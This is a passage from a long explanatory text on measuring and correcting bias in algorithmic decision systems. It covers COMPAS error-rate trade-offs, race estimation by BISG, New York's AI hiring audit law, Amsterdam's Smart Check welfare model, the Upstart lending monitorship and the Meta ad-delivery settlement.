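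Northpointe replied that COMPAS's flags were about equally accurate for both groups. Of the defendants it flagged, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants reoffended. A judge would therefore have had no reason to discount a flag for a Black defendant.

Both sides had calculated correctly. Alexandra Chouldechova explained the conflict in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) with an identity that holds for any model that sorts people into two classes:

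FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *p* is the *base rate*, the share of a group that reoffends.
- PPV, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the *false-negative rate*, is the share of reoffenders whom the model does not flag.
- FPR, the *false-positive rate*, is the share of people flagged among those who do not reoffend.

The formula follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the model flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of people flagged wrongly, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false-positive rate.

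Suppose that 50% of the people in one group of 600 reoffend, and 30% of the people in another group of 600. In both groups, a model has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6, meaning that 60% of the people it predicts will reoffend do so, and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.35, meaning that it misses 35% of the people who reoffend.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 300 | 180 |
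| Flagged correctly | 195 | 117 |
| Flagged wrongly | 130 | 78 |
| Do not reoffend | 300 | 420 |
| False-positive rate | 130/300 = 43% | 78/420 = 19% |

The different base rates force this gap even if nobody marks down the first group. To lower the first group's false-positive rate to 19% without changing the PPV, the model would have to miss 72% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model's flags are never wrong.

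Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A score is *calibrated* if, in every group, the share of people with a given score who reoffend matches the risk that score represents. If a score is calibrated, two groups cannot have both the same average score among people who reoffend and the same average score among people who do not, again unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

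Mathematics alone cannot settle which measure matters more. A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the false-positive rate, since it describes the risk of detention for people like them. But that rate can change without any change in how the model treats anyone. Suppose the police begin arresting people for trivial offences, which adds 300 people to the first group whom the model does not flag and who do not reoffend. The number of false alarms stays at 130, but the false-positive rate halves to 22%. A gap in false-positive rates is therefore a reason to look further, but does not by itself prove that a model is biased.

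Equal calibration does not prove that a score is fair either. A lender could score people only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and repayment history, in order to refuse creditworthy residents of a minority district. The scores would still be calibrated if both groups repaid at the same rate within each neighbourhood. Every figure in the COMPAS dispute also relies on new charges to measure reoffending, so uneven policing can make a score look calibrated even if it exaggerates Black defendants' risk of committing crimes.

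### What courts use

US courts mostly compare selection rates and ask whether chance explains the difference. Chien and colleagues found that plaintiffs often add regressions, and that in cases about algorithms they use paired tests, analyses of proxies and comparisons of how well a model performs for each group. Plaintiffs must also link the disparity to the practice they challenge, which is difficult if a model is one part of a longer process. A settlement can set its own measure, as when Meta agreed with the US government to reduce the difference between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and those who saw it.

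Equal false-positive rates, calibration across groups and searches through every subgroup still appear mostly in research papers. This is partly because a disparate impact claim begins with who was excluded, and a model with equal error rates can still exclude one group more often. Calculating error rates also requires outcomes for everyone, and an employer doesn't know how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Error rates are more useful when someone can later check whether the model was right, as with face recognition. The Federal Trade Commission's complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, for example, concerned false matches that were especially likely for Black, Latino, Asian and female customers.

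The 1978 guidelines contained an idea close to calibration. Under them, a test may be unfair if one group scores lower without performing worse on the job. To check this, an employer needs performance records for enough people from each group, including some with low scores, whom it would normally reject.

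## Why users and auditors miss it

Most of these tests need data on applicants' protected characteristics, their results or their later performance. When an employer rents its hiring software, the applicant, the employer and the vendor each hold part of this information, and some of it has never been recorded.

### Who knows what

Kim and Eisler (2026) explain in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that rejected applicants may not know software was involved, and cannot tell which of several programs for reading, filtering and scoring résumés led to the rejection. Applicants also see only their own results, whereas a disparate impact claim requires results for whole groups. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday, applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. Many of the rejections came outside business hours, and one came less than an hour after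 he applied. The timing suggests that software was making the decisions, but it does not show how applicants of other races or ages fared.

The employer sees the scores and knows whom it hired, but most employers lease their software. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that neither the employer nor the auditor it hires typically has access to the vendor's training data. An organisation can also overlook a pattern in its own decisions. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* gives the example of a bank that automatically refuses loans on its website. The bank could turn down a disproportionate share of women without either the bank or the women noticing.

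The vendor has the training data and the weights, but it may never learn how well its customers' hires performed. Customers also set their own cut-offs, so the same scores can produce a large disparity at one company and none at another.

Outside auditors depend on what the audited organisation gives them, and that organisation often chooses and pays the auditor. *Access Denied* (2025) reports that access is especially hard to get for systems the public does not use directly. It also warns that organisations can give auditors data and explanations that make a system look fairer than it is.

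### When nobody recorded race

US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but for most loans other than mortgages it also generally bars them from collecting data on applicants' race. Lenders can invite applicants to state their race voluntarily for compliance checks, but some will decline. Other organisations never asked for this information. Missing ages raise a similar difficulty in *Mobley v Workday*. In the European Union, the AI Act lets some developers use sensitive data to look for bias.

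US auditors often fill the gap with *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which estimates a person's race from their surname and address:

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / Σ [P(*r′* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r′*)]

Here P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with surname *s* who belong to group *r*, and P(*g* | *r*) is the share of all members of group *r* who live in area *g*. Both come from census data. The sum adds the same product for every group so that the probabilities total 1.

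Suppose that 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white, and that an area is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black people in the country and 1 in every 100,000 white people. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for Black people and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for white people, so someone with that surname in that area has a 1.2/1.9, or 63%, probability of being Black. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024) gives a real example, in which a person called Diaz in one postal district has an 81% probability of being Hispanic and 13% of being white.

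The formula assumes, not quite correctly, that a surname gives no information about where someone lives once their race is known. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) notes that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. The formula's estimates of race are still fairly accurate. The larger problem is that accurate estimates of people's race can still give a badly wrong measure of the gap between groups.

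Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, illustrate this with a lender that has 100 applicants in a rich neighbourhood and 100 in a poor one. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and everyone else belongs to group B. The auditor knows these shares but not any applicant's race. One method assigns each person to the more likely group, so everyone in the rich neighbourhood counts as group A. Another divides each person between the groups, so an applicant from the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 in group B. The table adds another lending policy to their example.

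| Lending policy (invented) | Real gap in A's favour | Gap if auditor assigns people | Gap if auditor divides people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the rich neighbourhood, nobody in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Approve 80% of A and 40% of B in both neighbourhoods | 40 points | 16 points | 6.4 points |
| Approve 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighbourhood, 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |

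When the lender looks only at the neighbourhood, assigning each person to a single group exaggerates the gap, because the auditor counts 30 approved members of group B as group A and 30 rejected members of group A as group B. Dividing each person between the groups gives the right answer. When the lender favours group A in both neighbourhoods, both methods miss most of the gap, because neither accounts for differences in how the lender treats neighbours from different groups. Both methods overstate the gap when the lender slightly favours group B among neighbours. BISG also uses surnames, which reduces these errors but doesn't remove them. A regulator that relies on it may therefore accuse a lender whose decisions follow income and overlook one that treats neighbours differently because of race.

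McCartan's team found a large error of this kind in North Carolina's voter records, which include race. The actual gap between Black and white voters' rates of Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but the most popular BISG method estimated it at 24.1. The team's own method estimated it at 48.5. That method assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area. This assumption is reasonable for party registration but risky for résumé software that may react to names.

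Using estimated race also distorts audits based on regression. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that each group's coefficient then mixes the true coefficients of several groups, which tends to pull minority groups' results towards the majority's. But the errors also vary with an area's wealth and racial mix, and in data on car insurance premiums in North Carolina they could either shrink or enlarge the estimated gap.

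Such errors can be expensive. Chen's team reports that US regulators used BISG to support a $98 million penalty against a car-loan company, and that critics said the method had overstated the disparity. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have since considered tests based on estimated race. An estimate can justify a closer look at a company, but without recorded race to check it against, an auditor cannot tell how large the error is or whether it overstates or understates the disparity.

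### What each kind of access reveals

Even an auditor who knows everyone's race must still decide what to examine. An auditor with *black-box access* can submit any application to the finished system and see the result. One with the model's weights can also look inside. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to both crash-testing it and inspecting every component.

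| Access to | What an auditor can find | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Groups with few examples, prejudiced decisions, unsuitable labels | How the finished model behaves |
| Inputs and outputs (black box) | The system's response to any test application | Why it responds that way, and what its developers intended |
| Weights and other internals | Explicit penalties in a simple model, traces of race or sex in a complex one | Whether a complex model's decisions depend on those traces |

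Training data can suggest how a model will behave but cannot establish it, because developers can build many different models from the same examples. A description of the training procedure has the same limitation, although it can expose a bad choice early. Around 2017, Facebook's software for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the procedure could have asked about that choice before it caused harm. Similarly, an auditor who read that the hospital software in Obermeyer's study predicted cost could have asked why it did not predict illness.

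Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access. It lets auditors test a system before it goes into use, does not require the vendor to reveal its code, and works the same way if the vendor changes the type of model. It also provides direct evidence about the system that makes the decisions. They concede that it isn't always enough. Black-box tests can reveal only what the auditor thinks to try, and they don't show what later happened to people. Obermeyer's team also needed patients' health records to show that patients with the same score were not equally ill.

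### Compulsory audits in New York

New York City has tried to make employers produce some of this evidence. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. Employers must have the software independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that the software is being used. The auditor must report selection rates and their ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the combination of the two, but not by age or disability. For software that gives scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median. The law requires employers to publish the ratios but doesn't set a minimum ratio that the software must meet.

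Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Two employers can therefore use the same model but have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

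In autumn 2023 Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to half an hour each. The students found 18 employers with published audit reports and 13 with notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, since an employer without a report might not use such software or might have decided its software was exempt. They call this *null compliance*. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

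Employers choose whether to publish their audit results, and a low ratio could help someone sue them, so the published results may look better than those of the market as a whole. Only nine of the 386 published ratios that Wright's team collected were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. But staff at auditing firms told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fell below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a year of non-compliance at $547,500, which could be much less than the cost of a discrimination case.

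Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. A single audit can contain dozens of ratios, so it can include one below 0.8 even if most are higher. The researchers were more worried that 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. The city's rules do not let auditors fill these gaps with estimates such as BISG, so auditors leave those applicants out of the calculation.

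To see how much this could matter, Gerchick's team worked out the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if every unclassified applicant belonged to it:

lowest rate = selected / (applicants + unclassified)

highest rate = (selected + unclassified) / (applicants + unclassified)

Suppose an employer selects 50% of white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, and another 50 applicants have not stated their race. The published ratio is 0.90. If all 50 were Black, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 30% (45/150, if none of them were selected) to 63% (95/150, if all were), and the ratio anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. If the unclassified applicants had the same racial mix as the others, 28% could be below 0.8.

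Even a complete audit may not describe the employer that publishes it. The law allows several employers to pool their data, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it, if any, came from the employer publishing the audit. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues doubted whether some of these reports had any connection with the tool's effects in practice. Comparing how many people in each group score above the median can also miss differences among the top scorers. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply and half of each group score above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them belong to one group, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

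The city did little to find such problems. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

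The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including those to interview employers and see demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money, staff and a commissioner with a more aggressive approach. These changes may lead to stricter enforcement of the hiring law. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such software affects employees.

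### Are algorithms easier to police than people?

Kim and Eisler think that most scholars have drawn the wrong conclusion from these difficulties. They argue that human judgement was "the original black box", and that courts developed disparate impact law to judge opaque decisions by their results. Algorithms, they say, make those results easier to measure. If few claims have succeeded, they think it is because victims lack information, not because the law is inadequate. Their argument relies on three properties of algorithms, which they call consistency, replicability and flatness.

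Consistency means that an algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, whereas a manager may judge two identical résumés differently at different times of day. Language models' answers vary somewhat, but Kim and Eisler reply that the pattern over many answers is stable. That is true of one version of a model with one set of instructions, but less true of a product that each customer sets up differently. A vendor's test with standard settings can miss a bias that appears only with a particular customer's prompt, as in the experiments by Karvonen and Marks.

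This also complicates the comparison Kim and Eisler draw between two lawsuits. In *Wal-Mart v Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together, because the company had left decisions to thousands of managers and no single practice connected those decisions. In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal judge called the company's recommendation system a "unified policy" and provisionally allowed a nationwide collective claim. Kim and Eisler take this as evidence that an algorithm is the kind of identifiable practice the law requires. But the judge was deciding who could sue together, not whether the system had discriminated. If Workday's customers used very different cut-offs and settings, the claimants may need separate figures for each employer.

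Replicability is the strongest of the three. A manager asked to repeat last year's decisions would know it was a test, and Cen and Alur add that people under examination can misreport whom they would have hired. An auditor can rerun a model with one feature removed and measure the difference, which helps show whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. But this works only if somebody has kept the right version of the model. Gerchick's team often could not tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits, because the reports gave no version number. Rerunning a model also cannot show how rejected applicants would have performed, so it may not settle whether the alternative would choose equally good workers.

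Kim and Eisler use "flatness" to mean that a model is a single process, with no mixture of mood, habit and office culture to disentangle. They consider a model's complexity irrelevant to an initial case, because the claimant only has to show what the model does, not how it works inside. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can read a neural network, but it applies only to the model, and a hiring decision may involve several models and a recruiter who sometimes ignores them. Kim and Eisler acknowledge that applicants cannot see which program in such a chain did what. An investigator with access could test each program separately, which would still be easier than analysing a manager's judgement.

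Kim and Eisler are right that a model is easier to test than a person, provided the tester can run it with the customer's own settings and knows or can control the applicants' race. Outsiders rarely meet both conditions. Their distinction between missing information and inadequate law is less convincing, because the law causes some of the gaps in information. US credit rules keep race out of most lenders' files, and California's privacy law does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments. Kim and Eisler recognise that trade secrets, limits on who may sue and doubts about vendors' liability cause problems in court, but they treat these as secondary to the failure to detect discrimination.

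The first of their three proposed remedies is to let testers send invented applications to algorithmic systems and sue over any discrimination they find. US courts have recognised testers' right to sue in housing cases since *Havens Realty v Coleman* (1982), and a federal court held in *Sandvig v Barr* (2020) that using fictitious profiles for such research did not violate the main US computer-crime statute. Testers would have to test each employer's configuration separately, and their paired applications could still miss a bias that works through proxies.

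Kim and Eisler's second remedy is to make employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms report the results by protected group. This would let regulators see patterns that no applicant can, but only where organisations hold the data. They modelled it on the annual workforce reports that the EEOC has since decided to end.

Finally, they want regulators to have a right to see the combined results of an algorithm's decisions, but not its source code or trade secrets. A regulator could then ask a vendor for separate figures for each customer, which would expose differences that pooled audits hide. The regulator would still need staff who can recognise a faulty audit, which New York's department did not reliably do even when it had the reports.

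## Why correction is difficult

A developer who learns that a model is biased can change the data before training, limit disparities between groups during training, or adjust the model's outputs afterwards. These methods require different amounts of information about people's race or sex, and most can fail without the developer noticing.

### Changing the data

The best way to fix a faulty label is to replace it with a better one. When Obermeyer's team changed the hospital's model to predict illness instead of cost, the share of Black patients among those it ranked highest nearly doubled. The model did not need data on patients' race, although the researchers needed it to check the result. This fix requires recording a new outcome, which is impossible for some outcomes, such as undetected crime.

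A builder who has to keep the old label can *reweight* the examples, so that some count for more than others in training. Suppose that caseworkers marked 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as suspicious, and that the builder puts the difference down to prejudice. Each file gets the weight

weight = number expected if group made no difference / actual number

Half of all the files carry the mark, so the builder would expect 50 marked files in each group. A marked non-Western file counts as 50/60, or 0.83 of a file, and a marked Western file counts as 50/40, or 1.25. For unmarked files the weights are swapped, with 1.25 for non-Western files and 0.83 for Western ones. In the weighted data the mark is equally common in both groups, so the model gains less from using nationality or a proxy for it.

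To reweight the training data, the builder needs to know which group each person in it belongs to, but does not need this information for new applicants. Reweighting does not separate the files that caseworkers marked unfairly from the rest of the 60, so it also gives less weight to justified marks. If the groups really do differ, this makes the model less accurate. Reweighting also balances only the training data, so it does not guarantee how many people from each group end up above the cut-off.

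### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighting on Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an unusually careful project. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those cases, and be less biased than its caseworkers. An investigation could be harsh, since officials could demand bank statements and visit applicants at home. The model used 15 features, excluding sex, nationality and ethnic background, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It learned from past investigations, whose labels depended partly on caseworkers' judgement.

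The city decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of each group, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly investigated women more often than men, but seemed slightly less likely to wrongly investigate foreigners than Dutch citizens.

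After the city reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality, that gap almost disappeared, but others grew. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be flagged by mistake, and that difference widened. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were mistaken also widened. This is the same kind of conflict between measures as in the COMPAS dispute. The city nevertheless wrote in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

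From June to August 2023 the city used the model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, which were hardly any better at finding problems. In November 2023 the city announced that it would stop using the model.

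The excess of investigations probably arose because the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training files were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients. A higher cut-off could have fixed that, but the low cut-off does not explain why the bias changed direction. Reweighting may have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the old ones. Lighthouse Reports could not determine the cause, partly because privacy law denied it access to individual records and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier figures. Amsterdam had tested the repair on real applications before the pilot, but the test did not predict what happened.

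### Removing a trait from a representation

Another repair tries to remove the protected characteristic from the data. In 2016 researchers found that word embeddings placed occupations such as "nurse" closer to "she" and occupations such as "programmer" closer to "he". They identified a direction in the embeddings that corresponded to gender and set the position of gender-neutral words along it to zero.

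Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg tested this method and a similar one in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). They took the words that had leaned most towards one gender before the repair and trained a model on 1,000 of them to guess which way each had leaned. On 4,000 other words, the model was right 89% of the time with the first method and 97% with the second, compared with about 98% before either repair. Words that had leaned the same way were still grouped together, even though the repair had removed the measured bias. "Nurse", for example, no longer leaned towards "she" but was still close to "receptionist".

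Later methods removed more. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020) proposed repeatedly finding and removing a direction that predicts gender, until a simple weighted sum can do no better than guess. A small neural network could still recover the words' original gender leaning 85% of the time. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that a single calculation can prevent any weighted sum from doing better than guessing, but the guarantee does not extend to neural networks, which can combine features in more complicated ways.

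Information that another model can recover does not necessarily affect decisions, so a builder has to test the decisions as well as the representation. The repair by Karvonen and Marks, which also works on a direction in the representation, nearly closed the gaps they measured in hiring. These methods require examples with known groups to find the direction, but they can then be used on new applicants whose group is unknown.

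### Training under a limit

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average error. A builder can add a limit on the gap in selection rates:

minimise (1/*n*) Σ loss(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

subject to |SR_A(*f*) − SR_B(*f*)| ≤ ε

Here *f* is the model, *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the features and label of person *i*, and the loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction. SR_A and SR_B are the two groups' selection rates, and ε is the largest gap the builder will accept. With ε at 0.05, training finds the model with the smallest errors among those whose selection rates for the two groups differ by at most five percentage points.

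Narrowing the gap in approval rates between two groups can make a model less accurate. For example, a lender might have 100 applicants from each group, of whom 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, so the approval rates would differ by 20 percentage points. To reduce the gap to 10 points, the lender would have to make at least 10 wrong decisions out of 200, which would lower accuracy to 95% at best. Closing it completely would take at least 20 wrong decisions and lower accuracy to 90% at best. Real models are never perfect, so a lender may be able to reduce the gap by exchanging one mistake for another, with little or no loss of accuracy. If prejudice distorted the labels, some of the apparent mistakes may even be correct decisions.

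The limit allows the lender to close the gap either by approving 20 more people in group B or by refusing 20 good borrowers in group A. The second option is called *levelling down* because it makes group A worse off without making group B better off.

The builder needs to know each person's group during training but can leave that information out of the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) found a drawback to this in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* They simulated a hiring model that had to narrow the gap between men and women without using sex as an input. This restriction led the model to use hair length as a proxy for sex, so it favored long hair, which had nothing to do with the job. That helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women.

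### Changing the cut-offs

The last repair leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off. Hardt, Price and Srebro showed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) how to choose cut-offs that equalise error rates. The deployer can do this even with a purchased model it cannot retrain, but must know every applicant's group when deciding.

In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated that if bail judges in Broward County detained the same total number of defendants but equal shares of Black and white ones, violent crime by those released would be about 9% higher than under a single risk cut-off for everyone. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), however, adjusted which cases models selected in several public policy problems, including housing inspections, and found the loss of accuracy negligible.

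Changing the cut-off for a group changes how many of its members are selected, but not how they are ranked against each other. If the hospital in Obermeyer's study had lowered the cut-off for Black patients, more of them would have entered the programme, but the software would still have ranked them by expected cost, leaving those with the poorest access to care at the bottom.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

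Correcting a model's bias may not require giving up any accuracy, because different models can make the same number of mistakes, but about different people.

| Model (invented) | Good borrowers refused, A | Good borrowers refused, B | Approved, A | Approved, B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 90% |
| Second | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 90% |

Neither model approves anyone who would default. The two models are equally accurate, but the ratio of selection rates is 0.60 for the first and 1.00 for the second. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*. It arises because features overlap, so a builder can often replace one with another, and because training involves choices that hardly affect overall accuracy. A builder who looks only at accuracy would choose between these two models by chance.

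The usual search for a *less discriminatory alternative* is simple in principle. The builder trains many models with different features and settings, measures each one's accuracy and disparity on people outside its training data, and keeps the sufficiently accurate model with the smallest disparity. Black, Koepke and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that the law should oblige companies to make a reasonable search before they use a model. A rejected applicant can hardly do this search, because it requires the company's data.

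A failed search does not prove that no alternative exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun addressed this in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024). They reversed the problem above, minimising the disparity while keeping error rates below a level the lender can accept. For models that are weighted sums, their method either finds a fairer one within that limit or certifies that there is none. The certificate covers only models of that form and the data used, so a lender could still find a fairer model of another type.

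Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) warned of *d-hacking*, in which a company tries so many models that one looks fair on the test data by luck. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), proved that the general problem of finding a less discriminatory model belongs to a class for which nobody knows an efficient method. They also showed that a less discriminatory model that meets a lender's needs can leave borrowers worse off, including those in the disadvantaged group. But searches that needed little computation worked well in their experiments, so the difficulty of the general problem doesn't excuse a company from searching.

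### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, a US company whose models assess consumer loans for banks and investors, became involved in a dispute over how much accuracy a lender must give up. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged similar borrowers more if they had attended colleges with mostly minority students. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. Relman Colfax's *Fourth and Final Report of the Independent Monitor* (2024) describes what followed.

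Upstart had already stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance test scores and instead grouped them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted those incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had the same average as the rest. The monitor found no sign that any single variable was a close proxy for race, national origin or sex, though its tests could have missed proxies formed by combinations of variables. It also found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate, and it identified an alternative that would have narrowed the gap. Upstart replaced its model before that analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended a method for future versions.

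The monitor and Upstart could not agree on when an alternative model was accurate enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing model scores 80 for accuracy, with an *Uncertainty Interval*, as the monitor called it, from 79 to 81. The monitor would accept an alternative that scores 79.5 because it falls within that interval. Upstart would estimate the difference between the two models directly, and would reject the alternative if it was worse by 0.5, give or take 0.2. Both calculations can be correct. The models are tested on the same applicants, so chance variation in the sample affects both scores in similar ways, and the difference between them is more certain than either score.

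Upstart argued that its business depends on giving investors the most accurate forecasts possible. Relman Colfax, the monitor, replied that a difference in accuracy can be statistically certain and still too small to matter. For example, a lender that would keep using a model after its performance slipped by 5% could hardly object to losing that much or less by switching to a model that helps Black applicants. The monitor added that lenders will rarely adopt an alternative if it must match the existing model's performance exactly, because they built the existing model to perform as well as possible on the same measure.

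The monitor has the stronger argument, but its interval is an awkward standard because uncertainty from sampling shrinks as a lender collects more data, while the money at stake stays the same. The monitor's own estimates of the commercial effects were mixed. The alternative model predicted defaults about as well as the existing one and seemed likely to bring Upstart direct gains, but it might have lost the company some goodwill among its lenders and investors.

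Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations. It now looks for alternatives whenever a group's approval rate is below 90% of the comparison group's, a stricter trigger than the four-fifths rule. It also developed its own search method, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and feeds back corrections. Upstart planned to use this method mainly for ratios below 80%. It said the method could substantially reduce the approval gap, but the monitor did not check this claim.

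### The settlement with Meta

*United States v Meta Platforms* forced Meta to repair a system already in use, and produced public figures on the result. The case began with a housing department complaint in 2018 and reached court on 21 June 2022. It was the U.S. Justice Department's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, according to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*. The government alleged that Meta let advertisers choose audiences by race, sex and other protected characteristics. It also alleged that Meta used such characteristics in a tool for finding people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and in the software that decided who in the chosen audience saw a housing advertisement. The government claimed both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

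Meta denied liability in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), which the court approved on 27 June. The company paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Act, and stopped offering the similarity tool for housing advertisements. It also promised to build a *variance reduction system*, which brings the people who see an advertisement closer to the people eligible to see it. The system measures the difference for sex and for estimated race:

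variance = ½ Σ |group's share of eligible audience − group's share of actual views|

The audience shares are weighted by how many advertisements each person normally sees. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 65% of the views, the variance is ½(0.15 + 0.15), or 15%. Meta would have to move 15% of all views from women to men for women's share of the views to match their share of the audience.

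The system does this through the auction for each advertising space. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule:

total value = bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score

Suppose a housing advertisement has a bid of 2, a 3% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.02. Its total value is 0.08 (2 × 0.03 + 0.02), so it loses to a rival worth 0.10. If too few men have seen the advertisement, the system might multiply the bid by 1.5 when a likely male viewer appears. The total value rises to 0.11 and the advertisement wins. The part that changes the bids receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's recorded sex or estimated race.

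The settlement set targets for the share of housing advertisements that must stay within a given variance. Meta hired the consultancy Guidehouse, with the government's consent, to check compliance. Guidehouse's *Meta VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024.

| Advertisements with over 1,000 views | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
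| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met every target for advertisements with at least 300 views. However, Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied and could not examine individual users' records. Meta estimates race from surnames and postal areas. This method produces the errors described earlier, and the results change with the level of confidence Meta requires before counting an estimate.

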